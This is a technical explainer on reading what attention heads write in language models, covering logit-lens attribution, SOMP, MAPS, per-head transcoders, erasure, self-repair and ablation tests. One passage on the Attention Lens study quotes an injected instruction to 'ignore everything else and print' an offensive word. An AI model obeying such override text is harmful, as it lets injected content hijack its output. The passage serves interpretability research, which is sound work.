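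It is also useful to compare an attribute's share with the shares for random word lists of the same length and similar word frequencies, because even random lists explain part of a vector. In Mistral-7B, whose stream has 4,096 entries, fifty random directions explain about 1.2% of any vector. Fifty random tokens explain more, because their rows tend to share a common direction, and a longer list gives the algorithm more words to choose from.

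### Choices that can mislead SOMP

The sum in step 1 grows with the length of a token's row. If the month direction in the example had length 5 instead of 1, its sum in the first round would be 300, and months would come before countries. Matching pursuit is normally defined for directions of equal length, but Basile and colleagues don't mention rescaling the rows. The original rows suit questions about logits, because a longer row turns the same output into a larger logit, while rows of length 1 suit questions about the output's direction. Row length affects the explained share only by changing the order in which tokens enter, since the least-squares fit can compensate for any length.

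The rows also need the same normalisation weights and centring as ordinary logit lens scores. Otherwise, the first token on a list may reflect only a direction that all tokens share.

Basile and colleagues average over prompt tokens, which can also favour the wrong heads. On a prompt of 40 tokens, a head that writes a month with a strength of 3 at the last position, and nothing at earlier positions, has an average strength of 0.075. A head that writes months with a strength of 0.1 at every position has a higher average, although it contributes only a thirtieth as much to the answer. To explain the answer, the analyst should run SOMP on outputs from the last position only.

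Word lists are rarely complete, which Basile and colleagues name as a limitation. An incomplete or noisy list can result in selecting heads for a different concept. A partial list can still work if its words resemble the missing ones. To test this with offensive language, the researchers used a language model to collect toxic words from Mistral's responses. When they inverted the outputs of 16 or 32 selected heads, Mistral also used fewer toxic words that they had kept off the list.

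Wrong entries in a word list can do more harm than missing ones. In Gemma3-12B, for example, word pieces led SOMP to heads that write letters. Ranking heads by explained share makes this mistake likely. Suppose a list has 50 sentiment words and 6 single letters, and a head adds 5 to each letter and nothing to the words. Its mean contribution over the list is about 0.5, but the six letter directions may explain nearly all of its output, so it can rank first for sentiment. Printing the tokens that SOMP chose for each top-ranked head reveals the problem.

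### Reading a head from its weights

A different way to avoid an unbalanced set of prompts is to use no prompts at all. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, describe a method called MAPS, which represents a head as a table with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. If $e_s$ is the embedding of token $s$, the entry for source token $s$ and target token $t$ is

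$$M_{s,t}=\langle e_s W_V W_O,\;u_t\rangle .$$

Normalisation and biases aside, this is what the head would add to the logit of $t$ if it attended only to a position containing the bare embedding of $s$. A high entry for "Paris" in the row for "France" suggests that the head can map countries to their capitals.

To test for such a relation, the analyst collects pairs like (France, Paris) and (Egypt, Cairo) and computes the proportion in which the second token's entry is among the $k$ highest in the first token's row. Elhelo and Geva used $k=10$ for most relations and 25 for Llama 3.1, which has a larger vocabulary. They count a head as implementing a relation if the proportion is at least 15%, a threshold they chose partly by comparison with randomly initialised heads. To find heads that suppress the second token, the analyst uses the lowest entries instead.

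This score gives every pair the same weight, so Cairo counts as much as Paris however often each appears in a dataset. Each relation also has its own score, so a rare one doesn't compete with a common one. Elhelo and Geva tested 20 algorithmic, knowledge, linguistic and translation relations in six models. Among the heads that implemented at least one relation, 38% in GPT-2 xl covered more than one of these four categories, compared with 20% in Pythia 12B and 11% in Llama-3.1 70B. These figures can't confirm or refute the estimate that 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small have several jobs, because 20 relations cover only a small part of what heads do, and the percentages leave out heads that implement several relations within a single category.

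To compare the weights with behaviour, the researchers ran prompts such as "This is a document about England" and checked whether the head's output ranked the related token equally high. In Llama-3.1 8B, the two scores correlated at 0.85 across heads for capitals. For the relation between a word and its last letter, the correlation was 0.67 when the researchers forced each head to attend only to the word, and 0.36 when the head could attend freely. The weights therefore show what a head can do with a token, which may differ from what it does in a given context.

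Experiments that removed heads also supported the scores. In Pythia 12B, accuracy on capitals fell from 97% to zero when the researchers removed the heads with the highest scores for that relation, but only to 95% when they removed the same number of random heads. Accuracy on control tasks barely changed. But the researchers could remove up to 150 heads at once, so the results support the ranking as a whole more than the label of any single head.

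MAPS can also suggest jobs that nobody has listed in advance, but here a new kind of weighting replaces the prompt mix. Simply taking the largest entries in the table favours tokens with long embeddings. Elhelo and Geva instead look for the source tokens whose embeddings the head stretches most, relative to their original length:

$$\sigma_s=\frac{\lVert e_sW_VW_O\rVert}{\lVert e_s\rVert}.$$

For each head, GPT-4o looked for a pattern in the 30 tokens with the highest ratios and the five highest-scoring targets for each token. It found one in 62% of the 2,224 heads of GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. In one such pattern, "day" leads to "month", "month" to "year" and "year" to "decade". In 80% of the cases that people checked, GPT-4o was right about whether a pattern was present.

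A list of the top 30 tokens can still omit a second attribute that the head writes. Suppose a head scales 60 country names by a factor of 1.5 and 12 month names by 1.2. Countries fill all 30 places, even though no prompt has favored them. Testing months as a separate relation avoids this problem.

The method also leaves out the part of the head that decides where to attend, so it can't show how often a mapping occurs in real text. It can only find functions that pairs of single tokens can express, which excludes most idioms and anything to do with position. It finds less in early layers, possibly because heads there write information for later layers rather than for the output. In middle layers, the vectors a head receives may differ greatly from plain embeddings, since earlier components have added to them.

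### A learned dictionary for each head

Token directions are convenient because each one corresponds to a known token, but a head may write something that no token describes. Sparse autoencoders learn their own directions, but Kissane and colleagues trained theirs on all the heads of a layer together, so they had to work out how much each head contributed to each feature.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, give each head an encoder of its own. For a layer with $m$ heads, let $x_k$ be the mixed value vector of head $k$, just before the output matrix. The network computes

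$$z=\sigma\big(W_1x_1,\dots,W_mx_m\big),\qquad \hat o=W_{\text{dec}}\,z ,$$

leaving out the bias terms. The function $\sigma$ makes most entries of $z$ zero. The training objective is for $\hat o$ to match what the whole attention layer writes to the stream. Researchers call such a network a transcoder, because its target is a later vector and not its own input.

Each feature in $z$ depends on only one head, so the analyst doesn't have to work out how much each head contributed to it. Ideally, a head with two jobs would have two groups of features that are active on different inputs. But if two heads share a job and only the sum of their outputs is interpretable, separate encoders split that job into two features that may both be hard to interpret.

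Liu and colleagues built their transcoders for the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They found that some heads respond mostly to writing in the picture and others mostly to objects. When they reduced the attention from the text-reading heads to the image patches, the model made fewer errors on pictures with a misleading word written across them. Accuracy on these pictures rose by 46.9% in the best case, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most about 1%. This is good evidence that the method can find heads with distinct roles, but it doesn't show that the method can separate two jobs within one head of a language model. In a language model, an analyst could get a separate token list for each feature by multiplying its output direction by the unembedding matrix.

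Frequency can matter too, because the training objective averages over a dataset. A job that rarely occurs in the dataset contributes almost nothing to the error, so the network may not learn a feature for it. Balancing the training examples helps only if the analyst already suspects the job exists.

The Attention Lens (2023) trains a linear map from each head's output to token scores. Basile and colleagues consider this too much computation for models with billions of parameters, because every head needs its own map. SOMP instead uses the model's existing unembedding matrix and needs no training.

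### Splitting the token instead of the head

All these methods treat a token, or a list of tokens, as one unit. Removing ambiguous words such as "track" from a list avoids false second jobs, but it also throws away information about which meaning the head supports. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, split the token's unembedding row into features that many tokens share:

$$u_t=\mu+\sum_i z_{t,i}\,f_i+\rho_t .$$

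Here $\mu$ is the average row, $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $z_{t,i}$ says how much of it the token uses, and $\rho_t$ is what the features fail to reconstruct. A sparse autoencoder trained on the rows finds the features, and each row uses at most 256 of them in the main experiments. The score of any vector $o$ for the token then splits in the same way:

$$\langle o,u_t\rangle=\langle o,\mu\rangle+\sum_i z_{t,i}\langle o,f_i\rangle+\langle o,\rho_t\rangle .$$

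When the analyst compares two tokens, the first term cancels. In one example, given the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", Qwen3.5-2B assigns "bug" a logit 20.37 higher than that of "insect". The features contribute 20.43 to this difference, and the remainder contributes −0.06. The largest features concern software defects, although the row for "bug" also contains features for insects.

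The formula is linear, so it also works for a single head's output, with the scale held fixed as usual. He et al. applied it to whole layers. The last layer of Qwen3.5-2B contributes only 0.7 logits in favour of "verify" over "assume" after a sentence about an unchecked source. Features related to checking add 3.5 logits, but other features cancel most of this. A small direct contribution can therefore be the sum of large opposing parts, and the same could be true of a head with two functions.

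The split is useful only if the remainder is small. He and colleagues tested 8,009 differences between logits in six models. For each one, they checked whether the features alone predicted which logit was larger and estimated the difference to within half its true value. They call the proportion of successes coverage.

| Measure | Sparse Readout Prism | Regression on the 128 nearest rows |
| --- | --- | --- |
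| Coverage, range over six models | 72–81% | 58–67% |
| Median relative error | 10.1% | 28.9% |
| Mean absolute error, in logits | 0.69 | 1.97 |
| Right side ahead | 92.6% | 85.8% |

Coverage fell from 97% for the largest differences to 23% for the smallest, while the average error stayed at about 0.7 logits. These errors are for the model's complete output vector. A head's output is much smaller, so its errors should usually be smaller too, but nobody seems to have measured them relative to the head's contribution. Analysts should therefore report the remainder with every reading of a head.

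The features also vary between training runs. A third dictionary trained for Qwen3.5-2B recovered 72 to 75% of the related tokens on which two earlier ones agreed. Two dictionaries can reconstruct the same score equally well but divide it differently among their features. Explanations are also long. In the same model, it typically takes 76 features to account for 80% of the absolute contributions.

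### When the fitting corpus changes the reading

He and colleagues developed their method partly to compare fitted lenses, such as the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens. They fitted the Jacobian lens to English and to Chinese text and applied both versions to the same internal states of Ministral-3-8B. The two versions gave different top tokens on all 80 prompts at the earliest of four tested layers, and on at least 64% of prompts at the other three. Two lenses fitted to different texts in the same language disagreed on only 1 to 10% of prompts.

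English and German share a script, but their lenses for Qwen3.5-9B still disagreed on up to 87% of prompts, so different scripts can't be the whole explanation. With a second type of lens, related to the tuned lens, disagreement between English and Chinese reached 94%. Fitting the Jacobian lenses on 300 texts instead of 100 changed the disagreement little.

Many of these disagreements are about wording more than meaning. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the United Kingdom, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave the Chinese word for London, and the same feature contributed most to both. But across all cases where the English and Chinese top tokens differed, the same feature contributed most to both tokens in only 44% of cases for Qwen and about 60% for Ministral.

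With a fitted lens, the reading of a head depends on the mix of text in the fitting corpus as well as the mix of prompts. Balancing the country and month prompts can't undo a bias that the lens acquired from that corpus. The plain logit lens avoids this particular problem because it has no fitted map. Anyone who uses a fitted lens should name the corpus and repeat the reading with a lens fitted to a different one.

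Sparse Readout Prism depends less on a corpus because it learns from the unembedding rows, but it still relies partly on text. Half of its training samples favour tokens that the model often predicts on English Wikipedia passages, and part of the objective protects the scores of the top predictions on English text. The split may therefore be less accurate for rare tokens and other languages.

### Choosing a method

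For a head with two known attributes, separate averages on balanced prompts are usually enough. The other methods are worth the effort when the attributes are unknown, when suitable prompts are hard to find, or when tokens are too coarse.

| Question | Method | What can still distort the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How strongly does a head write an attribute when a prompt calls for it? | Average over those prompts only | The word list and the mix within the group |
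| Does a head write countries more strongly than months? | Separate averages, or weights that balance the groups | Very small groups |
| How much of a head's output is about one attribute? | Score divided by output length, or SOMP's explained share on balanced prompts | Noise from tiny outputs; low shares for heads with several jobs |
| What does a head write, with no categories given? | SOMP with the whole vocabulary, plus its coefficients on each prompt | Jobs that are missing from the prompts; the length of token rows |
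| Which heads could turn a country into its capital? | MAPS with a list of pairs | Where the head attends in real text |
| Does a head have jobs that no single token names? | A learned dictionary for each head | Jobs that are rare in the training data |
| Which meaning of an ambiguous token does a head support? | Sparse Readout Prism | The unexplained remainder and differences between training runs |

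## Where the direct contribution differs from the causal effect

A component's direct contribution leaves out what later layers do with its output. They may copy it, cancel it, or use it to compute attention patterns. The total effect includes these later computations. An analyst measures it by changing the component's output during a run and recomputing all later layers.

Some heads affect the output almost entirely through later layers. For example, when GPT-2 small predicts the name that occurs only once in the prompt, one group of heads changes the queries of later heads so that they attend less to the repeated name. The later heads then copy the correct name to the output. The first group's direct contribution doesn't include its effect on these later heads.

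Suppose an analyst ablates component $c$. If all contributions use the divisor of the normal run, the change in the logit of token $t$ splits into three parts:

$$\Delta\text{logit}_t=\Delta C_c+\sum_{k}\Delta C_k+\Delta N .$$

Here $C_c$ is the direct contribution of the ablated component, the sum covers all later components $k$, and $\Delta N$ is the part due to the change in the final divisor. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the last two terms must together have added 0.3.

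### Erasure

A later component can read what an earlier one wrote and write its negative. Elhage and colleagues suggested that this clears out old information to make room for new, because a model has far more neurons and head dimensions than the residual stream has dimensions.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a small research model with four layers. They measured how much of one vector $b$ is present in another vector $a$ with the projection ratio

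$$\text{PR}(a,b)=\frac{\langle a,b\rangle}{\lVert b\rVert^2}.$$

Suppose an early head writes (2, 0) and a later head writes (−1.8, 0.6). The dot product of the two outputs, divided by the squared length of the early one, is −3.6/4 = −0.9, so the later head removes 90% of what the early head wrote. For a token whose direction is (1, 0), the two contributions are 2 and −1.8. A ranking by positive contributions puts the early head first, although only 10% of what it wrote is left at the output.

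Head 2 of layer 0 in GELU-4L behaves much like this early head. After it writes, the ratio of the residual stream to the head's output stays at about 1 until the attention heads of layer 2 reduce it to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that layer write in the opposite direction and together remove a median of 91% of the head's output. To test whether these six heads respond to that output, the researchers subtracted it from the input to their value vectors. The ratio after layer 2 then stayed at 0.91.

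The researchers next looked for tokens whose unembedding rows align with the head's output, and wrote four prompts that the model completes with these tokens. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", where the model puts "bottom" 1.07 logits ahead of "top". In the others, the model follows "Michigan" with "State", "def" in Python code with a double underscore, and "Seventh-day Adventist" with "Church". The head's direct contribution favors the right token in all four prompts, but it hardly changed when the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text, so the head can't have been using the prompt to find the answer. The same replacement greatly changed the contributions of four other high-scoring heads.

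The researchers chose the tokens in these examples to fit the head, so the examples show that attribution can be misleading, but not how often it is. In an ordinary sample of training text, the erasing heads cancelled an average of about 61% of the head's contribution to the margin between the model's top two predictions.

An analyst can notice erasure by computing the projection ratio of the stream to the head's output after each later layer. A falling ratio isn't proof, since an unrelated component may happen to write in the opposite direction. The analyst therefore also needs an intervention like the one on the value vectors. Janiak and colleagues also recommend using prompts with different correct answers. A head that always raises the logit of "bottom" helps on one prompt and hurts on others, so its average contribution to the correct answer is small. This doesn't work for a fixed word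 list, because the head adds the same amount to "bottom" on every prompt. In that case, the analyst has to subtract the score on prompts that don't call for the attribute.

Chen and colleagues found a related pattern in GPT-2 small by passing direct contributions back through the network. Components in layer 0 received high credit whether or not the prompt contained the naming task, much as a constant bias would. Components that earlier interventions had tied to the task appeared far less often when the prompt did not contain it.

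Research on larger models suggests that cancellation is widespread, although it compares whole layers instead of heads. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers write on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the outputs of neighbouring layers partly oppose each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. How much the second layer removes also depends on the relative lengths of the two outputs. If they are equally long, it removes about a fifth of the first layer's output.

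The researchers also tested whether a layer responds to the output of the layer before it. When they doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the output, the next layer, for some layers, wrote in the direction of the removed output instead. Among the directions in which a layer writes most strongly, the next layer cancels some almost completely and reinforces others.

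GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show this pattern. Readings from GPT-2, which much of the early research used, may therefore understate how often later layers cancel a contribution in Llama or Gemma. This is uncertain because cosine similarities between layers don't show which heads or tokens are affected. The GELU-4L case spans two layers, so it isn't an instance of this pattern.

### Self-repair

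After an ablation, later components often make up for part of the loss. The most systematic early study is by Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training text, replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on unrelated text, and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct contribution:

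$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta C_c .$$

For many heads in later layers, ablation reduced the output less than the head's direct contribution predicted, and the same was true in other models. The models rarely repaired the loss completely. The amount of repair varied widely from token to token for the same head, and sometimes exceeded the loss, so that the model did better without the head. For some heads with large direct contributions, the size of the contribution barely predicted the effect of ablation.

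The researchers expected later heads and MLP layers to do nearly all the repairing, but the final normalisation also plays a part. Let $S$ be its divisor before the ablation and $S'$ the divisor afterwards. If no other component reacts, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta C_c .$$

A head that writes in the same direction as the rest of the stream makes the stream longer. Removing the head shortens the stream, which lowers the divisor and scales up the remaining contributions. For one head in Pythia-160M, this happened on 91% of the tokens where its direct contribution was highest, and on all of them when the researchers replaced its output with zero.

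A small change in the divisor can make a head's causal effect much smaller than its direct contribution. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a centred logit of 15, and removing it makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.3 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the change in normalisation alone offsets more than half of the expected 0.5 drop.

The result is different if the analyst measures the correct token's margin over a rival token. Suppose the rival has a logit of 14 and the head contributes nothing to it. After the ablation, the correct token's logit is 14.79 and the rival's is 14.28, so the margin falls from 1 to 0.51. The direct contribution predicts almost exactly this drop, because the new divisor also raised the rival's logit.

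Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. They treat this figure as rough, because ratios on single tokens can be extreme and they had to cap them between 0 and 100%.

MLP neurons repair in another way. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct contribution in more than 40% of the cases examined. The neurons that repair a head differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that repaired the most on more than 16% of tokens.

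Later heads can also replace earlier ones. In the naming task, some later heads start to copy the right name once the usual copying heads are removed. Rushing and Nanda suspect that these later heads could always copy the name but normally don't because the earlier heads have already copied it. When the researchers gave them the residual stream that the earlier heads read, they began to copy names. But some kinds of head, such as induction heads, don't seem to have such replacements.

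### Self-repair in newer studies

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) also found self-repair in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, but its size depended on the model. They removed heads that retrieve the right name in the naming task, and split the repair into changes in the heads that normally suppress the name, in all other components, and in normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, with ten heads removed, the repair was 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression contributed 0.32 logits and other components 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation.

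The researchers repeated the experiment on six Pythia models and compared them at the same loss of direct contribution. The table shows the smallest and the largest.

| Effect on the margin between the two names | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct contribution removed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repair by the rest of the model | About 0.55 | About 0.12 |
| Change in the margin | Up by about 0.05 | Down by about 0.38 |
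| Suppression on a normal run, as a share of the margin | About 25% | About 5% |

The small model has more suppression to release. In the large model, the direct contribution predicts the effect of ablation much more accurately. The OPT models show a similar trend, but all these figures come from a single task, which is too little evidence to conclude that self-repair hardly matters in large models.

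Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components that seem to compensate for an ablation were already opposing the ablated component on the normal run. They dispute the view that self-repair is too noisy to have a single explanation. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on judging statements true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carry about half of the effect on the verdict, and changed the activation of these core neurons in steps.

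They express each step as a dose $\lambda$, which is 1 for the normal activation and −1 for the activation on a matching statement with the opposite answer. For most of the later directions they examined, the effect on the verdict follows a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda .$$

A negative slope $\gamma_r$ means that the direction $r$ opposes the core neurons. Of 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. The lines also predicted the results at doses the researchers had held out. In GPT-2 small, seven of ten heads in the naming task followed the same rule, all with negative slopes.

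This could explain some of the noise, because the same ablation can be mild on one prompt and extreme on another. If a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one, setting it to zero is a dose of −2, which goes beyond full reversal. If the activations are 3 and −3, setting it to zero is a dose of 0, which only removes the difference.

In this experiment, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 30% estimate, because Ahmad and colleagues measured a margin between answers, which a change of scale usually affects less than it affects a single logit. They also changed the activations differently. Their explanation is convincing for this task, but they chose directions whose weights relate to words for truth and falsity, and ordinary text rarely comes in pairs with opposite answers. It is therefore unclear how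 much of the noise on general text follows the same rule.

Training can also change the amount of repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) finds that fine-tuning a model on the naming task increases the self-repair of one of its name-copying heads. An ablation result from a base model may therefore not hold after fine-tuning.

To detect self-repair, an analyst needs to measure a component's direct contribution and the effect of ablating it on the same prompts. If the two differ, recording the contributions of all later components with and without the ablation shows which of them changed. Averages aren't enough, because repair on some tokens can cancel damage on others.

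### Components that act through the scale

A component can also affect the output by changing the divisor during a normal run. The clearest examples are the entropy neurons described in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024). These last-layer neurons have large output weights but contribute almost nothing to the differences between logits.

Some components write in directions that the unembedding matrix shrinks almost to zero. In GPT-2 small, this applies to about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions. Writing in these directions increases the stream's norm without favouring any token. The final normalisation then divides by a larger number, which moves all centred logits towards zero.

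Suppose two tokens have logits of 6 and 3, and all other tokens have negligible probability. The first has a probability of about 95%. If a neuron multiplies the divisor by 1.5, the logits become 4 and 2, and the probability falls to about 88%. The order of the tokens stays the same, and the logit lens gives the neuron a score of zero for both tokens.

To measure this, the researchers set single neurons to their average activation, once with the divisor free to change and once with it held at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the effect on the model's loss was about the same both times. For six confidence neurons in GPT-2 small, the effect was much smaller with the divisor fixed. They also found confidence neurons in several other models, the largest being Llama 2 7B.

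One of these neurons is particularly active when a text repeats itself and the model predicts the next token with high confidence. Suppressing its activation reduced the entropy of the output distribution by up to 70%. The neuron seems to work as a hedge, since it slightly worsens correct predictions but prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

Stolfo and colleagues also describe token-frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. The logit lens detects these neurons, but an analyst may read their token lists as noise or look for a meaning the tokens don't share. One such neuron in Pythia-410M lowers common tokens and raises rare ones. This brings the model's predictions closer to overall token frequencies, because the model otherwise predicts common tokens too often. Plotting a neuron's logit contributions against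 log frequency shows what it does.

Attention heads change the scale as well. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, subtracted each head's output from the final stream of GPT-2 small and recomputed the divisor. This left the outputs of later layers unchanged, so any difference from the usual direct contribution came from normalisation alone. The difference averaged 49% of the size of the recomputed effect, with a wide confidence interval of 30% to 66%. As in the earlier example, the error should usually be smaller for a margin between two tokens than for a single logit.

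Fine-tuning GPT-2 small to work with constant divisors removed the discrepancy, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at 58%. The confidence neurons were inactive in the GPT-2 models without normalisation, which supports the explanation that they work through the scale. The loss of GPT-2 XL rose by only about 0.03, so the models can perform almost as well without this mechanism. The largest model tested has 1.5 billion parameters, so these tests don't show to what extent larger models rely on such neurons.

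An analyst can find this kind of effect by computing a component's effect on the final logits twice, once with the recorded divisor and once with a recomputed one. If the first effect is near zero and the second is not, the component acts mainly by changing the divisor.

### Components that write for later layers

A logit lens reading can also look meaningless because the component doesn't write in terms of output tokens. Training fits the unembedding matrix to the final residual stream, but an early head can store information in any direction that later components can read, even if that direction doesn't match any token. The head's direct contribution is then accurately measured as near zero, but the head can still affect the output through those later components.

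Ahmad and colleagues argue that this problem has biased research on self-repair. Most earlier studies looked for compensating components by measuring their direct contributions, which are less informative for components further from the output. This could explain why those studies found compensating components mainly in late layers.

Some methods learn a translation to apply to a vector before reading it. The tuned lens learns one for the residual stream at each layer, so its translation reflects how later layers usually process the whole stream, not what they do with one head's output.

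In *Attention Lens*, Sakarvadia, Khan and colleagues (2023) instead trained a separate translation for each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. They trained each translation to produce token scores as close as possible to the model's own predictions. Each translation has about 38 million parameters, so together they have about 5.5 billion, many times more than the model itself. Training took about 1,200 GPU hours for each of the 12 layers.

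The number of parameters this design needs grows quickly with model size. For Mistral-7B, which has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, it would need roughly 134 billion.

The resulting lists can hint at what a head is doing. On a prompt to correct a sentence's grammar, the lens for head 8 of layer 9 gave mostly punctuation and common words such as "and". When the researchers added an instruction to ignore everything else and print "Nazi", the list included "German", "Holocaust" and "Reich".

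A learned lens can find information in a head's output that the model never uses. For example, a head might mark French text with a single number, in a direction the unembedding matrix maps to zero. A lens trained on the model's predictions would learn that this number goes with French words and would list them for the head, even if no later component read the number. Sakarvadia and colleagues had not yet checked their lenses against interventions and called this an essential next step. Their results also cover only GPT-2 small, so they offer little evidence about heads in larger models. As with other fitted lenses, the words a lens lists for a head can change with the text used to train the lens.

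If a head writes large-norm vectors that vary with the prompt but have no readable token list, it may well be writing for later layers. Ablating the head while holding the final normalization divisor fixed shows whether those layers depend on its output.

### The case for the direct contribution

Defenders of the method reply that it is meant for a narrower question. A component's term is still part of the sum for a logit even if a later component cancels it. Chen and colleagues write that their scores measure contribution under the computation the model actually performed, and that a large contribution need not be causally necessary. They present such scores as a complement to interventions.

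There is also evidence that quantities from a normal run can predict causal effects. In Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, each component was scored by how strongly it feeds later attention heads and MLP layers, and these connections were then cut. Within a layer, the rank correlation between the score and the damage from cutting was between 0.72 and 0.96. However, the scores measure connections between components, so this result is stronger evidence for scoring connections this way than for logit lens readings.

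Ablation doesn't settle how important a head is either. Rushing and Nanda point out that it puts the model into states that may never occur on real text. If a head has a high direct contribution but the model compensates fully for its removal, one can call the head either irrelevant or important but replaceable. Rushing and Nanda are less worried about studies that only need to separate important components from unimportant ones, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest.

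This defence works for claims about what a head writes, but not when an analyst uses the direct contribution to explain a prediction. The label "writes months" is still true if a later head erases the output, and self-repair after an ablation doesn't change what the head contributed on the original run. But although head 2 of layer 0 in GELU-4L adds to the logit of "bottom" on the cupboard prompt, the model doesn't predict "bottom" because of anything that head read from the prompt.

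## Testing attributions by intervening on the model

An intervention can show whether an answer depends on what a head writes. But a drop in performance isn't enough to confirm a logit lens reading, because damaging a head that many tasks rely on also lowers performance on the attribute in question.

### Fixing the claim and choosing the intervention

The analyst should write down the claim before the test, including the heads, the token list and the predicted result. For example, the claim might be that changing 16 chosen heads will reduce correct country answers more than other correct answers. The analyst should also fix the number of heads in advance, because trying 8, 16 and 32 heads and reporting only the clearest result will overstate the effect. The test prompts should differ from the ones used to choose the heads.

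The common interventions replace the head's output $h$ with another vector. If the divisor stays fixed, each one changes $C$, the head's direct contribution to a token, by a known amount.

| Intervention | New output | Change in the direct contribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero ablation | 0 | $-C$ |
| Mean ablation | The head's average output | $\bar C-C$ |
| Swap | The head's output on another prompt | $C'-C$ |
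| Rescaling by $\alpha$ | $\alpha h$ | $(\alpha-1)\,C$ |
| Sign reversal | $-h$ | $-2C$ |

Zero ablation is the simplest intervention, but it also removes anything the head writes on every prompt, which later layers may rely on. Mean ablation keeps that constant part. Swapping in the head's output from another prompt uses an output that occurs in practice, but it adds that prompt's content as well as removing the original.

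Mean ablation can understate the function a polysemantic head performs most often, because the mean output preserves much of that function. In the earlier example with 80 country and 20 month prompts, the mixed head's mean output adds 2.4 to countries and 0.6 to months. Replacing the head's output with this mean lowers countries by only 0.6 on country prompts but lowers months by 2.4 on month prompts. The ablation therefore makes it look like a month head, while its average scores suggest a country head. Taking the mean over prompts that call for neither attribute avoids this distortion.

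### Why sign reversal is harsher than removal

Removing a head subtracts its contribution from a token's logit, while reversing the sign of its output subtracts that contribution twice. Suppose "France" has a logit of 10 and "Spain" a logit of 6, and the head contributes 3 to "France" and nothing to "Spain". If nothing else changes, removing the head lowers the logit for "France" to 7, still above "Spain", while reversing its output lowers it to 4, below "Spain".

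A wrong answer after a reversal shows that the head can push the model away from "France", but the model might have answered correctly without the head. Reversal is reasonable for controlling what a model writes. It can also reveal a head whose removal has little effect because other heads supply enough support. Removal is the better test of whether the model needs the head.

Reversal doesn't isolate the direct contribution either. As Basile and colleagues point out, later layers read the reversed output too, so the result includes everything they do with it. If the reversal covers every position, it also changes what later heads can read from earlier tokens.

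To isolate the direct part, the analyst can take the stored final residual stream at the last position, subtract $2h$, and recompute only the final normalisation and the logits. In the example, this gives "France" a logit of 4 if the divisor doesn't change. If a full run with the same reversal at the last position gives 5.5, later layers added 1.5.

### Random heads and off-target effects

The same intervention on randomly chosen heads shows how much damage to expect from changing that many heads. The random heads should come from the same layers, because heads matter more in some layers than in others. Basile and colleagues drew ten random sets for each test, each with as many heads per layer as the chosen set, and excluded all heads that their method had selected.

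Ten random sets are enough to detect a large difference but not a small one. If the chosen heads were no different from random ones, they would still do more damage than any of the ten sets about once in eleven tests. With 99 random sets, this would happen once in a hundred tests.

The analyst also has to measure everything the intervention wasn't supposed to change. If $\Delta$ is the relative drop in performance, one number combines both comparisons:

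$$D=(\Delta_{\text{target}}-\Delta_{\text{other}})_{\text{chosen}}-(\Delta_{\text{target}}-\Delta_{\text{other}})_{\text{random}} .$$

Suppose changing the chosen heads lowers performance by 40 percentage points on country questions and 15 on others, while changing random heads lowers it by 3 and 2. Then $D = (40 - 15) - (3 - 2) = 24$ percentage points.

This number can still be misleading if country questions are more fragile than other questions. A control that uses random heads can't detect this difference if those heads do almost no damage. A stricter control uses heads that do a similar amount of damage overall but that the analyst chose in another way, for example for a different attribute.

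### Country questions and toxic text

Basile and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which heads to reverse: by SOMP's explained share, by the mean logit that the logit lens gives the attribute's tokens, and at random.

In Mistral-7B, reversing 8 or more of the heads that SOMP chose for country names noticeably lowered performance on trivia questions whose answer is a country. Performance on other questions fell more slowly. Some loss is expected, since these questions can require knowledge about countries too. Reversing random heads made no significant difference.

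Reversing the heads with the highest mean logits also hurt performance, but equally on country questions and other questions. This also helps rule out the fragility explanation. If country questions were easier to disrupt, reversing these heads should have hurt performance on them more than on other questions.

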